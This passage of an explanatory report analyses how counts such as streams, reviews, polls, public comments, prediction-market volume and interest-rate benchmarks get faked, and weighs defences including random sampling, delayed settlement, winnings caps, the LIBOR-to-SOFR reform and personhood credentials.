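| Bluesky | 11.6 cents | 55% | not tested | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 cents | 39% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 cents | 22% | 99% | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 cents | 4% | 100% | 68% or 83% |

(The prices are in euro cents. The text and the table of the study disagree about TikTok.)

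Platforms removed an average of 50% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024 and about 20% in 2021. But removing an account often doesn't remove its activity from the public counts. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of the fake activity. Bluesky deleted over half of the accounts and left all of the fake activity, so the like counts on its posts still included the fake likes.

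Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms. Five days later, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. TikTok, the only company that agreed to discuss the results, removed the fake activity only from the posts the researchers showed it.

TikTok let through none of the fake comments the researchers ordered on advertisements, and Facebook let through under 1%. On Instagram, which has the same owner as Facebook, vendors delivered more than three times as many as ordered. Platforms may guard activity around paid advertising more carefully, but Instagram's result doesn't fit that explanation.

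AI played only a small part in the experiment. The researchers showed that software could write, illustrate and publish posts on every platform without human help, but fake engagement did not arrive consistently faster or slower on AI-made posts than on those made by people. The engagement came from commercial vendors, whose accounts the researchers describe as spam bots. As long as most of these cheap fakes stay in the count, a buyer has little reason to pay for sophisticated AI agents.

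### When the fakes turn up after the payout

The vendors delivered about 76.5% of the order within three days, compared with 96% in 2024. This is an improvement because it gives platforms more time to act. But the researchers measured removals after four or five weeks, and many statistics determine payments or decisions long before then. Kalshi had already paid out on "Earrings" by the time Spotify removed the fake plays, and Amazon often deleted fake reviews only after the sellers had profited from them.

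An operator that still holds the money can refuse to pay it, as Spotify did with the royalties on "Earrings". Once the money is gone, someone has to find the recipient and prove the fraud, and there may be nothing left to recover. For example, the FTC suspended most of its judgment against TruHeight because the company couldn't pay.

Payments for the fakes can also be hard to trace. Latvian investigators could reliably trace only four of the ten transactions, all in cryptocurrency. The other six went through intermediaries that pool many customers' money. One vendor, thought to be based in Russia, had received about $265,000 at a single address in 26 months. Even a complete trace would begin with the seller, while the person who profited from the false number is one of the seller's customers.

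### Why many of the accounts flagged are real

Suppose that 1% of a platform's 100,000 accounts are fake, and that a detector catches 99% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real accounts. It catches 990 of the 1,000 fakes but also flags 990 of the 99,000 real accounts, so half of the flagged accounts are real. That share depends heavily on how common fakes are.

| Share of accounts that are fake | Fakes flagged | Real accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are real |
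|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 8% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 91% |

Low rates of fake activity are realistic for some counts. Apple's *Measuring Impact* puts manipulation on Apple Music at "well below 1%", though that is the company's own figure and concerns streams, not accounts. Detectors may do worse in use than in tests. According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), tests often overstate accuracy because they compare bots with randomly chosen users. Real people who post as often as bots would be harder to tell from bots. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of real accounts, three-quarters of the accounts flagged in the 1% example would be real.

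A second test can help if it makes different mistakes. If an equally accurate, independent test checked the 1,980 flagged accounts, it would flag 980 of the fakes again but only about ten of the real ones. But two tests are rarely that independent. Someone who uses a virtual private network and an unusual browser may fail several device and network checks for the same reason. Asking the account's owner for an explanation would add more information than another browser check.

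The damage from an error also depends on what the operator does next. If Spotify left 1% of genuine plays out of a chart, evenly across all songs, hardly any ranks would change. If it removed a musician's songs on the same evidence, the musician could lose an income. An operator can therefore reasonably exclude plays on weaker evidence than it would need to punish someone.

### Musicians who say they bought nothing

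In February 2024 the distributor TuneCore removed 23 albums by the musician Benn Jordan from all platforms, according to MusicTech's *Benn Jordan vs TuneCore*. TuneCore said an internal investigation had confirmed evidence of abnormal streaming. Jordan, who had 1.6 million annual listeners, denied fraud and said there had been no warning.

A fraud warning alone can lead a musician to withdraw his music. Saving Country Music's *Slackeye Slim Latest to Pull Music Amid False Streaming Fraud Notices* describes how Slackeye Slim, a TuneCore customer since 2008, received a notice about artificial plays. He faced removal of the music concerned and a monthly penalty for each track. When he couldn't get an answer from customer support, he took all his music offline to avoid the charge.

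A filter can correctly flag fake plays and still lead to a penalty for the wrong person. The Playground's *Streaming Platforms Under Fire* reports that Matthew Whiteside, who runs a small label for experimental classical music, had three albums removed after someone added them to suspicious playlists without his knowledge. Resubmitting them cost $40 each, and they could be removed again for the same reason. The pop singer Levina lost music because she was mistaken for another artist of the same name.

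Outsiders can't check the musicians' claims without the services' data. Smith also said he was innocent. The Dallas Observer (2025) points out that a service that believed every denial would soon fill up with bot playlists. The Music's *How Could This Happen?* reports that Spotify uses both manual and automated reviews. A human reviewer may be able to confirm that bots played a song without learning who paid for the bots.

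Distributors also have more to lose by keeping a suspicious song than by removing an innocent one. Something similar happened with copyright in October 2026, when DistroKid removed many tracks while it faced a lawsuit from Universal Music Group. Houghton (2026), in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit*, reports that some of the affected artists say they did nothing wrong. When plays look fake, a service could withhold the royalties on them and leave the song online until the musician has had a chance to respond. This would keep fakers from earning money on those plays without taking down innocent musicians' catalogs.

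### AI agents that act for real users

Most filters try to separate bots from humans, but people now have software do many things for them. If a subscriber tells an AI agent to play dinner music, software starts the music and a person listens. A filter that rejects automated browsers would discard that play but accept the false survey answers from Op4G's "ants", who were human.

Cloudflare argues that websites should ask what a visitor is doing instead of whether it is human, since there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". IBM's *The web's top user?* reports that in June 2026, bots made 57.6% of the requests in Cloudflare's data. This doesn't mean that most visitors are bots, because one program can make thousands of requests.

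Companies that measure audiences haven't decided how to count AI agents. Barrett Media's *If AI Is Part of the Audience, How Should It Be Counted?* quotes a summary of the current rule for advertising: "If a human didn't see it, it doesn't count." The Media Rating Council, which audits audience measurement, expects to finish new standards in early 2027. Its *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists agent activity that involves a human among the "grey-areas" those standards must address.

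The right test depends on what the number is supposed to measure.

| Count | A better question than "bot or human?" |
|---|---|
| Plays of a song | Did anyone listen? |
| Comments to a regulator | Did the named person approve this comment? |
| Answers to an opinion poll | Is this the respondent's own opinion? |
| Product reviews | Did the reviewer use the product? |

In a poll, an AI agent's guess at its owner's opinion is a false answer even if the owner asked for it. Detecting that a program is operating the browser is easier than determining whether the owner asked for the answer or whether it reflects the owner's opinion.

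Cloudflare proposes anonymous digital tokens that let a person or an agent show that they have passed a check or stayed within a limit, without revealing who they are. The tokens could stop one party from acting thousands of times, but they wouldn't show whether anyone listened to a song. They could also exclude honest people. If websites gave tokens only to devices that certain manufacturers had certified, people with older phones would not be counted.

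## Which measurements are hard to fake

Digital tokens might keep AI agents out of a poll, but they can't stop someone from heating a thermometer. The table compares the main cases by who could change the number, what each fake cost and how many fakes it took.

| Case | Who could add to the number | Main cost of a fake | Fakes involved | Gain | Corrected before settlement? | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
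| Michael Smith's songs | Anyone with an account | Subscriptions | About 4 billion plays | Over $8 million | No, not for years | Generated the songs |
| Danish streaming case | Anyone with an account | Subscriptions | 5.5 million plays in one week | $290,000 | No | Nothing known |
| "Earrings" | Anyone with an account | Subscriptions | 523,000 plays | Up to $63,000, if one party held all the bets | No, a day late | Nothing known |
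| Paris temperature | Anyone who could reach the sensor | Getting to the sensor | One reading | $21,398 | No | Nothing known |
| Five-minute bitcoin bets | Anyone with enough money | Losses on bitcoin trades | A few seconds of trading | $8.2 million (estimate) | No | Nothing known |
| Median Strategies polls | The hoaxer | Almost nothing | A few polls | None known | Nothing to settle | Nothing known |
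| British churchgoing survey | Panel members | Time spent answering | Unknown | Gift cards | Nothing to settle; withdrawn after a year | Nothing known |
| Op4G surveys | Staff and their recruits | Paying the "ants" | Unknown | $10 million billed, prosecutors allege | No | Nothing known |
| Westwood's poll experiment | Panel members | Panel accounts | 10–52 answers | None | Not tested | Wrote the answers |
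| FCC comments | Anyone | A name, often stolen | Nearly 18 million comments | Contractors' fees | No | Nothing known |
| South Coast emails | Anyone | A name and an email address | Unknown share of 20,000 | Perhaps a defeated rule | No | Disputed |
| Amazon reviews | Buyers | A free product | Enough to double new reviews | About four extra sales a week | Often over 100 days late | Nothing known |
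| GitHub stars | Anyone with an account | Accounts | Usually dozens or more per project | Attention, or victims for malware | No fixed settlement | Nothing known |
| Arena simulation | Any voter | Viewing comparisons | 696 votes | None | Not tested | Recognized the model's answers |

In most of these cases, the organization that published the wrong number lost little from the error. Streaming services owed the same total in royalties no matter what Smith's bots played, and Météo-France had no part in the bets on its thermometer. Corrections usually came after the money had been paid out. Among the real schemes in the table, only Smith's is known to have used generative AI, so a defense that stops only AI agents would have missed nearly all the others.

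The gain per fake varies enormously. Smith earned about 0.2 cents per play, someone who held all the bets on "Earrings" would have made 12 cents per play, and the Paris trader made $21,398 from a single reading. An extra cost of one cent per play would have ended Smith's business but taken only about $5,200 from the $63,000 at stake on "Earrings".

Faking pays when q × G > F + c × N + L. A defense can therefore lower the chance that the fakes survive until settlement (q) or the gain (G). It can also raise the setup cost (F), the cost per fake (c), the number of fakes needed (N) or the expected penalty (L).

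### Choosing whom to count

Random selection by the measurer mainly raises N. A faker who needs 2% of a poll's answers, as in the earlier two-point example, has to control about 2% of the list the pollster samples from. That is 2,000 accounts in an opt-in panel of 100,000, but 600,000 homes on a list of 30 million postal addresses, and the faker has to be able to collect the mail at each home.

Random sampling protects against fakes only if the sample comes from a list that is hard to join many times, as with the probability samples that contradicted the British churchgoing survey. If Spotify calculated its chart from a random tenth of its accounts, bots would make up about the same share of the sample as of the whole service.

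People may answer dishonestly even when a survey draws them from a good list. Someone who receives an invitation by mail may let an AI agent fill in the online form, though this adds only one false answer. Many people also ignore the invitation, and whoever runs the survey can make up answers, as Op4G allegedly did. Random surveys are too slow and expensive for a daily chart. An agency that must accept comments from everyone can't choose its commenters, but it can pick comments at random and ask the people named on them whether they sent them.

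### Counting only actions that cost money

A platform can raise c by counting only paid actions, such as plays by subscribers or reviews by buyers, but the payment has to grow with the number of fakes. Each of Smith's accounts cost about $2.50 a month, which is expensive compared with a phone verification, but it could play about 19,000 songs in that time, or about 75 for a cent.

The payment also has to go to someone other than the faker. An Amazon seller who refunds a reviewer gets most of the purchase price back, so the "Verified Purchase" label costs the seller much less than the product's price. Dividing royalties user by user deters faking because a fake account can't return more than it paid in.

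Charging people to participate gives richer people more influence. That is acceptable for a sales chart, which is supposed to measure spending, but not for a public consultation. A platform can instead ignore new accounts, but a vendor can open thousands of accounts now and sell them next year.

### Several sources and longer periods

Using several independent sources raises N, because a faker has to tamper with more of them, and lowers q, because each attempt is another chance to get caught. Suppose a faker has a 50% chance of heating one thermometer unnoticed. If the bet settles on the middle of three readings, the faker has to heat two thermometers, and the chance of heating both unnoticed is 25% if the two attempts are independent.

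The sources have to actually be independent. Bitcoin exchanges aren't, since their prices follow one another. Several news organizations reported the Median Strategies polls, but they all relied on the same invented figures. Opt-in panels may not be independent either if the same fraudulent respondents join several of them, so five such polls could all contain the same error, and averaging them wouldn't remove it.

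Averaging over time can make manipulation much more expensive, as it did for the bitcoin bets, but it does much less against bots on monthly subscriptions. The roughly 820 accounts that could have pushed "Earrings" to first place for a day would have cost $2,100 for a month. If the bet had depended on the monthly total and the song had needed half a million extra plays every day, the same accounts could have supplied them for the same $2,100. A monthly total would still have helped, because Spotify would have had weeks to notice the manipulation.

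### Waiting for corrections

Delaying settlement lowers q. Spotify removed the fake plays of "Earrings" two days after the surge, so a one-week delay would have given Kalshi the corrected total before it paid. At 4% interest, a week's delay costs honest winners less than a tenth of a cent per dollar.

A delay is useless if the publisher doesn't correct the number or the contract ignores the correction. With "Earrings", it would have helped only if Spotify had revised its daily chart and Kalshi had accepted the revision. A contract can also give the publisher too much power, since an employee who has placed a bet could decide what to correct. An exchange could reduce that risk by requiring the publisher to state its reasons for removing plays before anyone knows which song will benefit.

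Many decisions, such as a shopper's purchase or a board's vote, can't wait for a later correction. The operator has to catch the fakes before it publishes the counts behind them.

### Limiting the money at stake

An exchange can lower G by limiting how much each trader can win. If Kalshi had capped winnings on "Earrings" at $1,000 per person, someone who wanted $63,000 would have needed 63 people or false identities. The limit works only if the exchange can tell its customers apart, and it doesn't stop a trader from placing similar bets on several exchanges, or two dozen friends from pooling theirs.

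The limit on a bet should depend on how hard the number is to manipulate. A bet on one thermometer might need a very low limit, while a bet on the average of many stations could safely have a higher one. Financial regulators have faced the same problem with interest rates, where the sums were millions of times larger.

### From LIBOR to SOFR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. A panel of banks submitted figures every day for several currencies and loan periods. These banks allegedly raised or lowered their figures to benefit other parts of their business, according to Brattle's *From USD LIBOR to SOFR* (2023). Barclays, UBS, Deutsche Bank and others faced criminal charges, as well as fines and settlements totaling billions of dollars.

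The formula gave some protection because it dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions and averaged the rest, according to a guide from the Nigerian bank Stanbic IBTC. But a bank could still move the average with a figure that the formula threw out. Suppose 16 banks submit 3.01%, 3.02% and so on up to 3.16%. The middle eight average 3.085%. If the bank at 3.05% submits 3.30% instead, the formula discards its figure, but the bank at 3.13% moves into the middle group and the average rises to 3.095%.

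That is only a hundredth of a percentage point, but it is worth $25,000 on a $1 billion contract tied to the three-month rate. A false submission cost the bank nothing unless it was caught. In the cost condition, c was zero, N was one and G was huge, so only the expected penalty could deter the bank.

Regulators first tried to repair LIBOR by having banks base their submissions on actual loans whenever possible, but there weren't enough loans. Randal Quarles (2018), then a vice chair of the Federal Reserve, estimated in his speech *Introductory Remarks* that banks made about $500 million of three-month loans on a typical day, in only six or seven transactions. Around $200 trillion of contracts depended on dollar LIBOR, or $400,000 for every dollar of those daily loans. Banks had to fill the gap with their own judgment, and some became reluctant to submit figures at all.

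In 2014, American authorities set up the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC) to find a replacement for dollar LIBOR. In 2017 it chose the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US Treasury securities in the repo market. The last panel-based dollar LIBOR rates ended on June 30, 2023, according to ARRC's *Transition from LIBOR*.

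The loans behind SOFR totaled over $700 billion a day when Quarles spoke in 2018. The daily total had grown to between $2.1 trillion and $2.3 trillion in late October 2024, according to the New York Fed's *Secured Overnight Financing Volume* (2024), and to between $3.1 trillion and $3.4 trillion from February 6 to March 13, 2026, according to its *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data* (2026).

SOFR is a volume-weighted median, so half of the money is lent at or below the published rate and half at or above it. On March 13, 2026, the rate was 3.65% on $3.164 trillion of loans, and a quarter of the money was lent at 3.71% or more. To push the median up to 3.71%, a manipulator would have to add about $1.58 trillion of loans at higher rates, roughly 3,200 times the daily volume behind three-month LIBOR. If the loans between 3.65% and 3.71% were evenly spread, raising the rate by just a hundredth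 of a percentage point would take about $260 billion.

A manipulator would also gain less from SOFR than from LIBOR. Many SOFR contracts combine the daily rates over the whole interest period, so one false daily rate affects only about a ninetieth of the period in a three-month contract. On $1 billion, raising one day's rate by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $278, compared with $25,000 for the same change in three-month LIBOR.

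The reform also limits how much money depends on a weaker number. Some borrowers want to know their interest rate in advance, which isn't possible with overnight SOFR. CME Group therefore publishes Term SOFR, a forward-looking rate derived from trading in SOFR derivatives. In its closing report, ARRC (2023) recommends using Term SOFR mainly for business loans and keeping it out of most derivatives, so that its use stays in proportion to the trading it is based on. CME wrote these limits into its license. In May 2026, the New York Fed's Reference Rate Use Committee (2026) reaffirmed them after members discussed interest in using Term SOFR for another kind of loan.

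LIBOR included the risk that a bank might fail to repay, while SOFR leaves out nearly all of that risk because the lender holds Treasury securities as collateral. A lender that wants its interest income to rise when banks seem more likely to default may therefore prefer a rate like LIBOR. Several companies offered such rates, and auditors stated that they met international principles for benchmarks. In July 2023, IOSCO, which wrote the principles, reviewed several of these rates and found that they failed key parts of them, partly because the loans behind the rates were too few and unreliable.

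Replacing LIBOR took nearly nine years, billions of dollars and an act of Congress. Much of the work went into old contracts that didn't say what should happen if LIBOR disappeared. Anyone who writes a bet on a chart or a temperature can avoid that expense by naming a second source in advance.

### When traders trade with themselves

SOFR is based on transactions instead of opinions, but people can fake transactions too. In *wash trading*, which US law prohibits, someone buys and sells without really changing their position, usually by trading between their own accounts or with a partner.

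The main advantage of counting transactions is that someone who lends to a stranger at the wrong rate, or sells a contract too cheaply, loses money to the stranger. Wash trading, in which the same person controls both accounts, removes this advantage because one account gains what the other loses. Each fake trade then costs only the fees, plus whatever is lost when an outsider steps into the trade. SOFR has some protection because a bank or clearing house reports the trades and knows the institutions behind them, and because colluding firms would need hundreds of billions of dollars of loans to manipulate it. A market with anonymous accounts and no fees has neither protection.

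Polymarket was such a market for most of its history. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined its complete trading records from November 2022 to October 2025. The study flagged 14% of the 1.26 million accounts, about 176,000, and classified nearly 25% of the volume as likely wash trading, a share that varied greatly over time.

| Period | Estimated share of weekly volume |
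|---|---|
| December 2024 (peak) | Nearly 60% |
| May 2025 | Under 5% |
| Early October 2025 | About 20% |

Sports contracts had the highest share over the whole period, 45%, compared with 17% for elections and 3% for cryptocurrency. In one week of March 2025, the estimate for elections reached 95%.

The method starts with accounts that keep closing their positions instead of holding them until the bet settles. Honest market makers do this too, so the researchers also looked at each account's trading partners. Each account gets a score for how often it closes positions, and the software repeatedly blends that score with those of its partners. If the two parts have equal weight, a wash trader who deals only with other wash traders keeps a score of 1, while a market maker drops to two-thirds if its customers all hold their contracts until settlement and trade with nobody else.

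No one knows the true share, because nothing in the records proves that a given trade was fake. Sirolly and colleagues found supporting evidence in direct money transfers between flagged accounts and in shared display names. Some groups contained tens of thousands of accounts that traded almost entirely among themselves. These groups typically lost money overall, which is consistent with wash trading because outsiders sometimes intercepted their orders.

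The likely motive was a reward from Polymarket. Users expected the company to issue a cryptocurrency token and give it to active traders, so trading more might earn them more tokens. Polymarket confirmed in October 2025 that it would distribute a token. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers don't suggest Polymarket was responsible for the trades.

Fake volume doesn't necessarily change a contract's price, but it can mislead people who take heavy trading as a sign that many people agree with the odds. Polymarket's home page also ranked contracts by the past day's volume, so wash trading could draw attention to a particular bet. A fee would raise c. At 1%, a million dollars of fake volume would cost $10,000, but honest traders would pay the fee too. Rewarding people for something other than volume would lower G without charging anyone.

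### Why separate accounts don't prove separate people

Limits per trader, caps on plays per account and one vote per user all fail if one person can open many accounts. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur studied this problem in networks where computers store or check one another's data without a central authority. He proved that one participant can always pose as several unless everyone has nearly equal resources and the whole network coordinates its checks.

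Without an authority to verify identities, a computer can confirm that two others are distinct only by setting a task that one machine couldn't do for both, such as solving a hard puzzle for each within a minute. But a participant with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve 100 puzzles in that time and pass as 100 participants. Making the puzzle harder would exclude the weakest honest participant before it stopped the stronger one.

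The tests also have to happen at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can use one machine to pass any number of tests in turn, each under a new name. Attackers can also exploit a system that lets accepted members vouch for newcomers. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, an attacker who controls three accepted identities can approve as many new ones as they like.

Douceur's proof concerns computers, but the same problems appear in counts of people. Typing tests and picture puzzles rely on each person having limited attention. Cheap AI agents weaken that limit because one person can now run many of them. Phone verification checks people at different times, so a SIM farm can use a number for the minute it takes to receive a code, then reuse it for another customer on a different platform. A public hearing is harder to fake because everyone has to be there at once.

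The remaining option is an authority that gives each person exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that this was the most common proposal in later research. It also notes that Douceur didn't explain how the authority should make sure nobody gets two.

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove online that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. It might do so in person, with an identity document or with a biometric scan. The applicant then stores the credential on a phone.

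When the person opens an account on a website, the phone sends a cryptographic proof that it holds a valid credential, but not the credential itself. It also sends a pseudonym derived from the credential and the website. If the same person tries to open a second account there, the pseudonym will be the same and the website can refuse the request. On another website the pseudonym is different, so the two sites can't link the accounts, even if they share data with each other and the issuer.

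This would raise c from the price of a phone verification to the price of using a real person's credential. It would also limit N to the number of people willing to lend theirs. N could be higher if a website accepts several issuers, since one person could get a credential from each.

The best-known system of this kind is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. Some of the researchers who proposed personhood credentials also worked at OpenAI. World photographs people's irises with a device called the Orb and gives many of them cryptocurrency in return. By May 2025 it reported verifying about 12 million people, far too few for most national polls or music charts to require its credential.

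Governments have larger identity systems with different aims. India's Aadhaar program has given identity numbers to more than a billion people and uses fingerprints and iris scans to catch duplicates, but it does not keep people anonymous to the services that use it. A 2024 European Union law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Holders can use it to prove a single fact, such as their age, but a service still needs a separate way to enforce one account per person.

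### Privacy and exclusion

Cryptography can keep websites from tracking a credential, but the issuer still has to learn something about each applicant. Biometric data are especially sensitive because people can't replace a leaked iris pattern the way they can a password. Spain's data protection agency ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting such data in March 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete Kenyans' data in May 2025.

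An issuer also gains power over people who need its credential. A government that could revoke credentials might silence a critic on every website that required one. Having several issuers reduces that danger but lets a faker collect several credentials.

Requiring a credential can bias a survey because it excludes people who lack documents, don't own a suitable phone or don't trust the issuer. Suppose 10% of the public has no credential. If 70% of that group opposes a rule, compared with 50% of everyone else, true opposition is 52%, but the survey will report 50%. The pollster would have kept out the bots but still be off by two points, which is as much as the 2% of fake respondents in the earlier polling example could shift the lead.

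A regulator that refused comments submitted without a credential would do more harm, because it might never hear from the one person who knew about a problem. It could instead accept all comments and report separately how many came from verified people.

### Renting a verified person

A credential proves that a person exists, but its owner can sell it. In 2024, Singapore's police were investigating seven people suspected of trading Worldcoin accounts. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred the company behind Worldcoin from paying people for iris scans, because the money could pressure poor people into consenting. The same people might also sell their credentials for a small sum.

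The effect of renting identities depends on how much someone can do with each one. The table compares the 26-cent average for an American phone verification with an invented rental price of $10. It counts only the cost of passing the identity check, not subscriptions or software.

| Target | Identities needed | At 26 cents | At $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place on Arena, 50 comparisons each | 900 | $234 | $9,000 |
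| 2% of a survey panel of 100,000 | 2,000 | $520 | $20,000 |
| "Earrings", 636 plays each | 820 | $213 | $8,200 |
| "Earrings", at most 10 plays each | 52,300 | $13,598 | $523,000 |

Faking the plays of "Earrings" would have been profitable even at $10 per identity for someone who stood to make $63,000. The credential would have made the scheme far too expensive if the chart had also counted at most ten plays per person per day. That cap would hardly affect the chart's accuracy, since few real listeners play one song more often than that.

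An issuer can make renting harder by having credentials expire or by requiring a fresh face or iris scan each time. The renter then has to pay the owner for every use instead of once, and the owner has to be available whenever the website requires a scan. But frequent scans are more intrusive for honest users, and they don't stop an owner who cooperates.

A credential also doesn't show that its owner listened to a song, used a product or holds the opinion they gave. Op4G's "ants" were real people, and many of them could have passed an iris scan and still made up their answers.
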